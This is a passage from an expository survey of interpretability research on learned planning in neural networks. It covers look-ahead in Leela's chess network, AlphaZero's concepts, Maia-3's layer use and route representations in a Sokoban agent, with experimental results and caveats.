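The other reading is that the network has absorbed planning done in training. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe a system for the board game Hex in which a tree search makes new plans and a neural network "generalises those plans". *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains this division of work. A search finds a strong move in one position but learns nothing that applies to other positions, while a network can apply what it has learned to them. Ruoss and colleagues use the phrase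 "amortized planning" in their paper's title to express the same idea, that the computation for planning is done in advance and its results are used for many later moves.

The second reading may mean only that planning helped to produce the network's weights, which is Sutton and Barto's planning in the background. That would not show that the network plans when it chooses a move, since planning also helps to produce a printed book of openings, which does no planning when a player consults it. The second reading may also mean, more strongly, that the network has learned a procedure for looking ahead and carries it out within a single pass, perhaps by working out a reply in one layer and using it in a later one. If so, the network would pass the tests for look-ahead even without a search program around it.

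### Why playing strength cannot decide

Two players can reach the same rating by different methods. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299 and Leela's older policy network 2292, although the first was trained on Stockfish's scores and the second on the games of a Monte Carlo search. A tablebase plays its endings perfectly by looking one ply ahead, while the club player with a plan for d5 would lose to every program in the table of ratings.

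A network that had only memorised positions could not play well, because nearly every new game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. A strong network must therefore generalise to new positions, which it can do by evaluating them well or by working out what happens next.

Puzzle scores don't measure a network's overall playing strength. In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, and it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points of playing strength. Puzzle scores also don't show how a network finds a move, even though the solution often depends on a move several plies ahead. A network may find a four-move mate because the pattern around the king resembles thousands of others, or because it represents the moves that lead to mate.

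*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) uses the label "long-term planning" for a position in which an earlier Chessformer network finds a famous king walk by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. The network could also have found the walk one move at a time, by judging each new position afresh. Another example in the paper is closer to a test of planning because it compares two versions of a position. When White has a pawn on b2, the network pushes a pawn to b4, which traps White's rook on b3. When the b2 pawn is removed, the trap no longer works and the network doesn't play the move. This is what we would expect if the network pushes the pawn because it traps the rook. But removing the b2 pawn also changes the pawn formation, so a network that had learned which formations trap a rook would respond in the same way.

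The number of layers offers a little more evidence, because a network that looks ahead in steps would need layers to carry them out. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The networks solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers help up to a point, as we would expect if the networks look ahead internally, but they also help networks recognise complicated patterns.

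Braun's network was trained more directly to predict later play, through an extra output that predicted the visit shares for the next search in the game, after the current move. Braun removed this output before the network played, but whatever the shared layers had learned from it remained. The network's rating cannot show whether the network uses that information to choose a move.

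## Future moves represented inside Leela's network

To find out whether a chess network works out later moves before choosing one, researchers have to interfere with its internal activity and see whether the choice changes, because they can't tell from its rating. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with one of Leela's networks, studying only its policy and leaving out the tree search. They found the first evidence of look-ahead in a chess network that runs no search.

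The network is a transformer that represents each of the board's 64 squares by a list of 768 numbers, called activations. Fifteen layers, numbered 0 to 14, update these lists in turn, and in every layer 24 attention heads pass information between squares. A move's final score depends on only two of the lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square where it lands, called the target. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

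### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, White has a knight on f4 and a rook on d4, and Black has a king on h8 and a pawn on h7. White moves the knight to g6 with check. Black must capture it with the pawn, and White then mates by moving the rook to h4. Moving the knight clears the fourth rank for the rook, and the pawn's capture opens the h-file.

At the start, the knight blocks the rook's path to h4. Even if the rook could get there, the pawn on h7 would shield the king. A player who considers only the present board therefore has little reason to connect h4 with the knight move. If the network's preference for the knight move depends on information stored at h4, that suggests the network has taken the rook move into account.

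Jenner and colleagues count every ply (one player's turn) as a move, so their "third move" is the rook move to h4, which a chess player would call White's second. Looking ahead to it means looking two plies beyond the move the network has to choose.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and looked for positions that would be hard for a network to judge at a glance. They ran the puzzles through a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million, and discarded any in which it gave one of the solver's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded puzzles that Leela's network failed, because they wouldn't know which line of play to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

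### Replacing the activations of one square

The main experiment uses activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input. For each puzzle, the researchers prepare a second board with one small change that spoils the solution. In the knight puzzle the change is on h6, where any piece would block the rook's check from h4.

Researchers run the network on the original board and an altered one and store the activations. They then rerun it on the original board, but after one layer they replace one square's activations with those from the altered board and let the remaining layers continue. If the knight move becomes less probable, the original activations contained information that the network was using. Repeating this for every square and layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 runs per puzzle.

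This leaves the network's input unchanged, unlike taking a pawn off the board. The choice of altered board still matters, because a pawn that attacks g6 would make the knight move worse for an obvious reason. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred alterations of each position and kept those that lowered the correct move's probability below 10% in Leela's network but hardly affected the weaker network. Of these, they used the one that changed the weaker network's probabilities least.

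They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. These were the average results at layer 10:

| Replaced square | Fall in log odds | A 50% move would drop to |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the third ply (h4 in the knight puzzle) | 1.88 | 13% |
| Strongest of the 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

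The 61 other squares exclude the altered square and the target of the first ply, which have large effects for uninteresting reasons. The two inputs differ only at the altered square, so it dominates the early layers. The network computes the move's score from the target of the first ply, so that square dominates the last layers. In the knight puzzle, the most important square is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the last layers. Neither of these reasons explains why h4 matters.

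The comparison is also strict, because the researchers picked whichever of the 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle and then averaged those effects. The third-ply target's effect was still more than three times that average.

Black's reply showed no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a different square from White's moves. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. Black's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and losing information about Black's best reply should not lower the network's rating of White's move. Minimax, by contrast, always requires the opponent's best reply to evaluate a move.

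### Cutting the connection from h4 to g6

Information at h4 can influence the choice of a move to g6 if an attention head carries it there. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was for information moving from the target square of the third ply to that of the first.

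They then ablated (removed) this connection by setting its weight to zero. Although the network has about 1.5 million such weights, removing this one lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the single weight had less effect, so the network must also have other ways to pass on the information or to find the move.

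Other heads appear to compute the consequences of a later move. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights match the moves of a knight, 27 that match those of a bishop and 29 that match those of a rook. When the third ply was a rook move, they blocked the flow of information out of its target square in the rook heads, leaving only the connection back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's move, but not what the rook would attack from its new square. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference.

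This experiment used only puzzles longer than three plies, so it excluded the knight sacrifice that ends with mate on h4. It is still the best evidence that the network does more than mark a square such as h4 as important, because the effect depends on which piece will stand there.

### Reading the rook move from the activations

Jenner and colleagues also tried to read the third ply directly from the network using a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations contain the fact in an accessible form.

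Their probe receives the target of the first ply, g6 in the example, and gives every square y a score. Apart from a constant, the score is

score(y) = (U × activations of y) · (V × activations of g6)

U and V are tables of learned weights that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The dot means multiplying the two results number by number and adding the products. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the target of the third ply. The design copies the way an attention head compares two squares. The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

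After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone could not have computed most of the answers. The task was somewhat easier because all the puzzles had a single clear line and the probe was given the square where the first move would land.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Patching and ablation address this problem by showing that changing the information changes the network's output. Together, the three experiments provide evidence that the network meets both tests for look-ahead, because it represents future moves and these representations influence its choice.

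### How much of chess this covers

Jenner and colleagues tested the network on puzzles they selected because look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. The averages cover only puzzles the network solved, so they do not show how it fails.

Most of the puzzles involve sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two plies land on the same square, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%. In those puzzles, cutting the one connection in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095, so the head may do something else.

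The researchers also required the weaker network to give Black's reply a probability of at least 50%. The line therefore had few plausible alternatives, and the experiments followed only that line. The experiments don't show whether the network compares several lines, which Jenner and colleagues would call search, or what procedure it uses to look ahead.

### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies later plies and alternative lines in the same network. The experiments on the third and fifth plies used the existing set of puzzles. For the seventh ply, Cruz collected about 2,200 more puzzles from a Lichess database of four million, with looser limits on how well the weaker network could do.

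Averages over all puzzles can hide differences between types, so Cruz labelled each puzzle with digits that show which successive moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares is 123. In 122, Black moves to a new square and White then moves to that square, usually to capture.

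| Pattern over three successive plies | Effect of patching the third ply | Effect of patching the fifth ply |
|---|---|---|
| Black captures the piece White just moved, and White then plays elsewhere | Strongest | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | Moderate |
| White follows Black to the same square | Weakest | Hardly any |

For the fifth ply, the pattern covers plies three to five, and the order is the same at both distances. Attention head L12H12 also passes information from the fifth ply back to the first, and sometimes to the third. There would be no particular reason to expect such similar behaviour if the network had memorised separate rules for two-move and three-move combinations. The results suggest that it applies one mechanism to different parts of a line, though Cruz also reports some five-ply patterns that don't fit this explanation.

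The evidence is weak for the seventh ply, White's fourth move. Patching its target square has a small effect in most types of puzzle, and a probe predicts the square only slightly better from Leela's network than from one with random weights. Cruz describes the seventh ply as near the limit of the network's look-ahead. That is only six plies beyond the network's own move, and an alpha-beta search routinely looks much further ahead.

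Probes could also find Black's replies with high accuracy, although the fourth ply, a move by Black, was harder to read than the fifth, a move by White. The network therefore represents the opponent's moves. However, patching the squares of Black's replies showed no strong direct effect, and neither study shows how the network uses these moves.

Different heads also seem to handle different kinds of position. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, is more important when it does not. Ordinary alpha-beta search treats a mating line like any other, except that it gives mate an extreme score.

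### Two lines at once

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz needed positions in which it gave each of two candidate first moves a probability of at least 30%. It also had to be confident about the next two plies of each line. The first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither the solution nor its rival could be a mate. Only 609 of the four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups in the published results contain 36 to 111 puzzles.

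Suppose the network gives moves A and B similar probabilities. Patching B's target square makes A more probable, but this tells us little because the network computes B's score from that square. Patching the target square of White's next move in the line starting with B is more informative. This often made A more probable too, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often made B more probable. So information about what follows B affects the choice between A and B, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines.

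The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line of play, with little mixing between lines. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, partly because in half or more of the puzzles the network was not evenly divided between the two lines. Comparing two lines is also much more limited than a full tree search.

Cruz had to hand-compose positions with two different mates in two, because the database contained none in which both were the network's top choices. Even in fairly simple positions of this kind, the network did not always choose a mate. A three-ply alpha-beta search would always find a mate in two.

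### Look-ahead or a very good pattern

Cruz writes that these experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Its training surely included many games in which a player sacrifices a piece on g6 and then mates with a rook on the h-file. The network might recognise the whole combination at once and store part of the pattern at h4.

A network that recognises a familiar pattern may still be looking ahead. A grandmaster who recognises the same combination also relies on a pattern, and still knows that the rook is going to h4. The network meets the two requirements for look-ahead if its stored pattern includes the rook's later move and what the rook will attack, and if removing this information makes the sacrifice less attractive. It is still unknown whether the network can work out a combination unlike any it has encountered before.

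Unfamiliar positions are a natural way to test this. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different network, also without search, and gave it positions very unlike those in its training data. It still chose legal moves and found good ones in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, it adapted to some extent but played worse than programs that search. Researchers would have to repeat the patching experiments on such positions to learn how the network found its moves, since good moves alone don't show that.

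### The preferred move at each layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to study how Leela's network arrives at its move. They take the activations after an early or middle layer, skip the contributions of all later layers, and pass the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They had to keep the later steps that rescale the activations, because the scoring part is built for inputs on that scale.

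For the knight sacrifice, the lens gives this sequence:

| After layer | Most probable move | Its probability | Probability of the knight move to g6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Queen to g8, check | 40.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | Rook to c4, attacking the queen | 69.4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | Rook to c4 | 14.9% | 10.8% |
| 9 | Knight to g6 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 12 | Knight to g6 | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 13 | Knight to g6 | 33.2% | 33.2% |
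| 14 (output) | Knight to g6 | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The network first ranks a check highest, then an attack on the queen, and ranks the sacrifice highest only in the second half of its layers. This timing fits the earlier experiments, because the probability of the sacrifice rises from 35.3% to 53.1% between layers 11 and 12, where L12H12 carries information from h4 to g6.

Versions of the network that stop at later layers also play much better chess. In a tournament between them, the version that stopped after layer 10 was rated 1082, the one that stopped after layer 13 was rated 1670, and the complete network was rated 2268.

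### Puzzles solved and then lost

In many puzzles, however, the lens shows the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer, but the network's output ranks another move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filter as the earlier studies, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle only if the network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played.

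In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The probability of the capture falls from 88.3% after layer 12 to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the output. The network retreats the queen to c8 instead, after which Stockfish scores Black's position at −4.87. Leela's value output gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it.

The network may not have worked out the mate before "forgetting" it, because an early layer can also pick the right move by luck. In this example, the capture was already the top choice after layer 0, with 45.7%, at a stage when the network seems to favour captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

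The third ply's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, judged against the effect of patching random squares. A probe found the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen example, cutting the single connection in L12H12 reduced the already small probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even that probability depended on look-ahead.

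Another experiment tested whether the network needed look-ahead to rank the correct move first before later dropping it. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut the head's 4,095 other connections. Also cutting the corresponding connection in a layer 13 head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because information may travel by other routes, but the middle layers may still have solved many of the forgotten puzzles without needing look-ahead.

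### A preference for safe play

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. The network still solves 63.4% of the puzzles after the last layer's attention heads, so most of the change happens in the one processing step that remains.

To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed terms from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine. For a term such as the safety of the player's own king, they calculated how much each legal move would change it, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the move's probability at a given layer. The probabilities in the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and attacked the opponent's king. Moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats got more weight in the late layers.

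They then tried to reverse the shift by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations. They used ordinary positions to calculate which change to the activations would make the network do more to reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles it had not been tuned on.

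In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions was much less effective.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but it doesn't prove that the network contains a separate rule about safety. Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, so any change that made the network play more boldly would be likely to recover some of them. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether their safety terms simply marked captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four terms worked better than that explanation predicted.

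The preference against giving away a queen is probably sensible in ordinary games, where doing so usually loses. The last layer also adds about 600 rating points in the tournament, so removing it to fix the problem would make the network play much worse. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training.

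### When look-ahead affects the move

One test for a plan is whether its aim affects the choice, and look-ahead must meet the same test. The forgotten puzzles show that a network can represent a winning line that influences its move probabilities and still play a different move. In the queen example, the connection from the third ply accounts for the difference between a probability of 5.8% and one of 1.0%, but the network retreats its queen in both cases, so the look-ahead doesn't change the move.

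The same caution applies to solved puzzles. The knight sacrifice has a probability of 70.7%, or log odds of 0.88. An average effect of 1.88 would lower the log odds to −1.00, a probability of about 27%. If all the other moves gained in proportion, the next most likely move, a pawn advance to a4, would rise from 5.8% to about 14%, and the network would still play the knight to g6. A large fall in log odds shows that the network uses the information, but the test also depends on whether the move changes.

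People normally run Leela with a tree search, which visits probable moves sooner, so a change in a move's probability can matter even when the top move stays the same. The engine played the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it searched eight positions, 92.0% when it searched 128, and 99.1% when it searched 2,048. The search soon reaches the position after the sacrifice, where the value output usually indicates the win.

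Without the search, the network passes the test in some positions and fails it in others, so finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its moves. The learned preference for safety does affect the choice of move, but it applies in every game, like the weights in Shannon's formula. The rook's arrival on h4 is specific to the position, but it is a single move. Finding out whether a network can hold an aim that leaves the moves open requires other experiments, such as breaking Leela's activity into simpler components, as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* does, or studying networks that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

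## Whether networks hold goals that span several moves

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents later moves, but that is much less than holding an aim such as getting a knight to d5. To find such an aim, researchers have to work out what the network's internal activity represents and whether any of it still affects the network's choices a few moves later.

### Separate pathways for rival moves

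The individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many computations. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues trained simpler substitutes for the parts of one of Leela's networks. Each substitute breaks the activity into 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Many features have a plain meaning. One is active only on squares with an enemy knight, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank.

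To trace how the network arrives at a move, the researchers removed features one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most. They then linked two features whenever removing the earlier one changed the later one, and they call the result a reasoning pathway.

In the main example, White can mate in one by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network ranks taking a knight on g7 with a pawn higher.

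| White's move | Probability | Probability without the feature for White's pawn on g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

The pathway for the mate contains information that the mate depends on. A bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and when Lin and colleagues blocked this information in three features, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by Black's rook, the probability fell to 9.3%.

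White's pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, but removing the feature that detects the pawn makes the mate the network's clear first choice. Lin and colleagues think the network gives too much weight to defence when the pawn is there. They tested one link in this explanation by suppressing a later feature connected with exchanging queens, which raised the probability of the mate by less than four percentage points. Removing the pawn feature raised it by 62 points, so most of the effect must come through other links. A player trying to mate would take on h7, since that ends the game and White's defences no longer matter.

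The network's top two moves usually depend on different features. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, but only 1.63%, or about three features, when the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the rival pathway by only 1.8%.

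Assessing moves in parallel counts as planning in the psychologists' sense if the assessment includes each move's consequences. Some of the published examples show this kind of look-ahead. For a knight sacrifice on e5, which the network gave 42.7%, the pathway includes a later queen move to f7 and a likely reply by Black. A goal-directed plan would also connect the candidate moves with one another. A player who wants a knight on d5 has the same reason for going through e3 as for going through b4, so moves that serve the same aim should share features.

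The small overlap is only weak evidence that no such aim exists. The top two moves may serve different aims, and the method tends to miss features that support both. Suppose two moves have a probability of 45% each, all other moves together have 10%, and a feature adds one unit to a move's raw score. If the feature supports only one of the two moves, removing it lowers that move from 45% to 23%. If it supports both equally, removing it lowers each only to 38%, so the feature is less likely to make the top 100.

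A better test would use positions where the two best moves are different ways of reaching the same goal, such as moving a knight from c2 to e3 or b4. Moves from the same square share more features whatever their goals, about 24 of 100, so these pairs should be compared with pairs of moves by one piece that serve different goals.

### Concepts drawn from lines of play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for aims by comparing whole lines of play. They define a plan as a sequence of actions taken for a reason, which they take to be one or more concepts, such as making the pieces more active. The final aim is always the best possible result, but they expect the intermediate aims to depend on the position.

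AlphaZero's tree search supplies a line it prefers and others it rejects. The researchers recorded the network's activity for every position in these lines. They then looked for a set of weights that gives each position in the preferred line at least as high a score as the corresponding position in a rejected line. Here is an invented example in which the activity consists of only two numbers:

| Ply | Preferred line | Rejected line |
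|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

Weights of 1 and 0 pick out the first number, which is higher in the preferred line at every ply, so these weights qualify as a candidate concept. Weights of 0 and 1 fail at ply 2, where the preferred line scores 1 and the rejected line scores 3. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the comparison.

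Schut and colleagues mainly studied a layer with 16,384 numbers per position. With that many numbers, some set of weights will separate almost any two lines of play, whether or not a concept lies behind the choice. They therefore kept only concepts they could teach to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activity from human games could account for them at least as well as activity from AlphaZero's games.

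Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts without being told what they were. Each attempted four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
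| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. This is encouraging for such difficult puzzles, but no comparison group studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players of this strength are less prone to it.

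One puzzle shows why people naturally describe AlphaZero's play in terms of plans. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. In one later line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. AlphaZero's search had examined this line, and a deep enough alpha-beta search could find the same detour by comparing scores, even though the detour looks like a means to an end.

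The concepts are more clearly general. The one behind the bishop move also applies to a quiet queen move in a very different position, and the grandmaster who studied both examples went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. But generality alone doesn't show an aim, since a bonus for rooks on open files also applies to many positions. To show an aim, researchers would need to find a concept that favours a particular goal in a position without fixing the moves used to reach it.

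Some evidence also suggests that concepts influence AlphaZero's choices. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a longer version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used test positions grouped by familiar strategic themes. When they strengthened the network's activity in the direction of a theme, it could find more of the recommended moves for that theme. They tested only themes that people had already labelled, so the experiment doesn't show that the new concepts have the same influence. Neither version tests duration, because every line comes from a search that starts from one position.

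### What deeper layers add

If a network made longer plans when it played better, we might expect it to need more layers to do so. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen Elo rating. The rating is an input, so an experimenter can raise the level of play while keeping the weights fixed, or "frozen".

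Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the raw score of a move changed. The average layer, weighted by these effects, shows how deep in the network the work takes place. If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average is

(2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3

If the effect of layer 6 rises to 3, the average becomes 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

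Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in 18 steps. The average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight moves that fork the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at every step for all four pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as important for knight forks. The head in layer 5 follows the geometry of knight moves quite precisely.

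Litman notes that research on human experts also finds that planning depth grows with skill. But a deeper layer doesn't necessarily deal with a later ply. If the deeper layers were working out later moves, puzzles with long solutions should shift more than those with short ones. Litman measured how much further the solution shifted than the best alternative in the same position, and found 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. These differences are within the margin of error. Even blunders shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, although the network became less likely to play them. The results are good evidence that Maia-3 uses more specialised calculations at higher ratings, but they don't show that it looks further ahead or adopts longer-lasting aims.

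### Readable plans in Sokoban

The evidence of planning is much stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. Researchers mostly use levels with an 8 × 8 board, four boxes and four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan can be a single sequence of moves.

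The agent in these studies is a network that runs its three layers three times at each step and keeps its internal state for the next step. It learned entirely from rewards, without a search program or a built-in model of what each move does.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The researchers trained small probes to read two facts about each square from the network's activity: whether the agent will later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the probes first show a short route for a box, then a longer one when the short route turns out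 to be blocked. In others the agent changes which box it will push to which target before it has pushed them.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They changed its internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as leading away from the short one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

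| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same test with random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same test with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the published examples, the rest of the represented route also changed to fit the new start. These experiments redirected the agent for an entire level, whereas the chess experiments changed the probability of one move. But Bush and colleagues repeated the change to the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would have stuck to the new plan by itself.

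Extra time improves the plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, giving it 15 more rounds of computation, and the routes they could read then predicted its later behavior better. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent also often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Giving it six steps to think first removed about 75% of these early circles, so it seems to walk most of them to gain time for planning.

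### Routes that carry over from step to step

Taufeeque and colleagues could predict more than 90% of an agent's box moves 50 steps ahead. This doesn't prove that the agent stores a route, because it might work out the same route again at every step. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues directly tested whether the agent stores its route.

Researchers found that a network playing a box-pushing game keeps its routes in particular channels, each of which mostly stands for one direction. If a channel for "right" is active on a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. Some channels hold directions for much later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second direction while the first box goes through, and a short-term channel then takes over.

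The researchers erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next but let the network recompute the channels from its latest observation.

| Memory wiped | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 channels that hold routes | 57.6% |
| 37 of those channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

This is close to the newcomer test for duration. It is strong evidence that stored routes matter, but it does not show whether they act as commitments or only save time. The network runs just nine layers per step and needs several steps to complete a difficult route, so a copy without stored routes has to start again with too little time. An engine with an empty transposition table is at a similar disadvantage. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by wiping the routes, letting the agent stand still until it had formed new ones, and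 checking whether it returned to its original choice between two equally good plans.

The agent doesn't always stay with a choice. In a simple level with two equally good paths, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. In another, Taufeeque and colleagues steered it along a route for four steps, and when they stopped, it worked out a shorter route and took it. Switching to a better plan is sensible, but going back and forth between equally good plans wastes effort, which commitment is supposed to prevent.

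The 2025 study also explains how the agent revises a route. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, leaving room for another. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The earlier study found no sign that the agent compares the values of complete plans, though with low confidence. The 2025 study suggests that the agent usually takes whichever route connects first, which tends to be the shorter one.

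| Test | Chess networks | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Future positions are represented | Later moves in selected puzzles, with weak evidence at the seventh ply | Routes for the agent and the boxes, up to 50 steps ahead |
| The aim is more general than a move | AlphaZero's concepts apply to many positions, but nobody has shown one goal with several routes | In some levels the agent finds a new route for a box |
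| The aim affects the choice | Later moves and familiar strategic themes can change the chosen move | Changing a route redirects the agent for a whole level |
| The aim lasts over several moves | Not shown | Wiping the stored routes causes many failures |
| The aim is revised when it fails | Not shown | The agent erases blocked routes and builds others |

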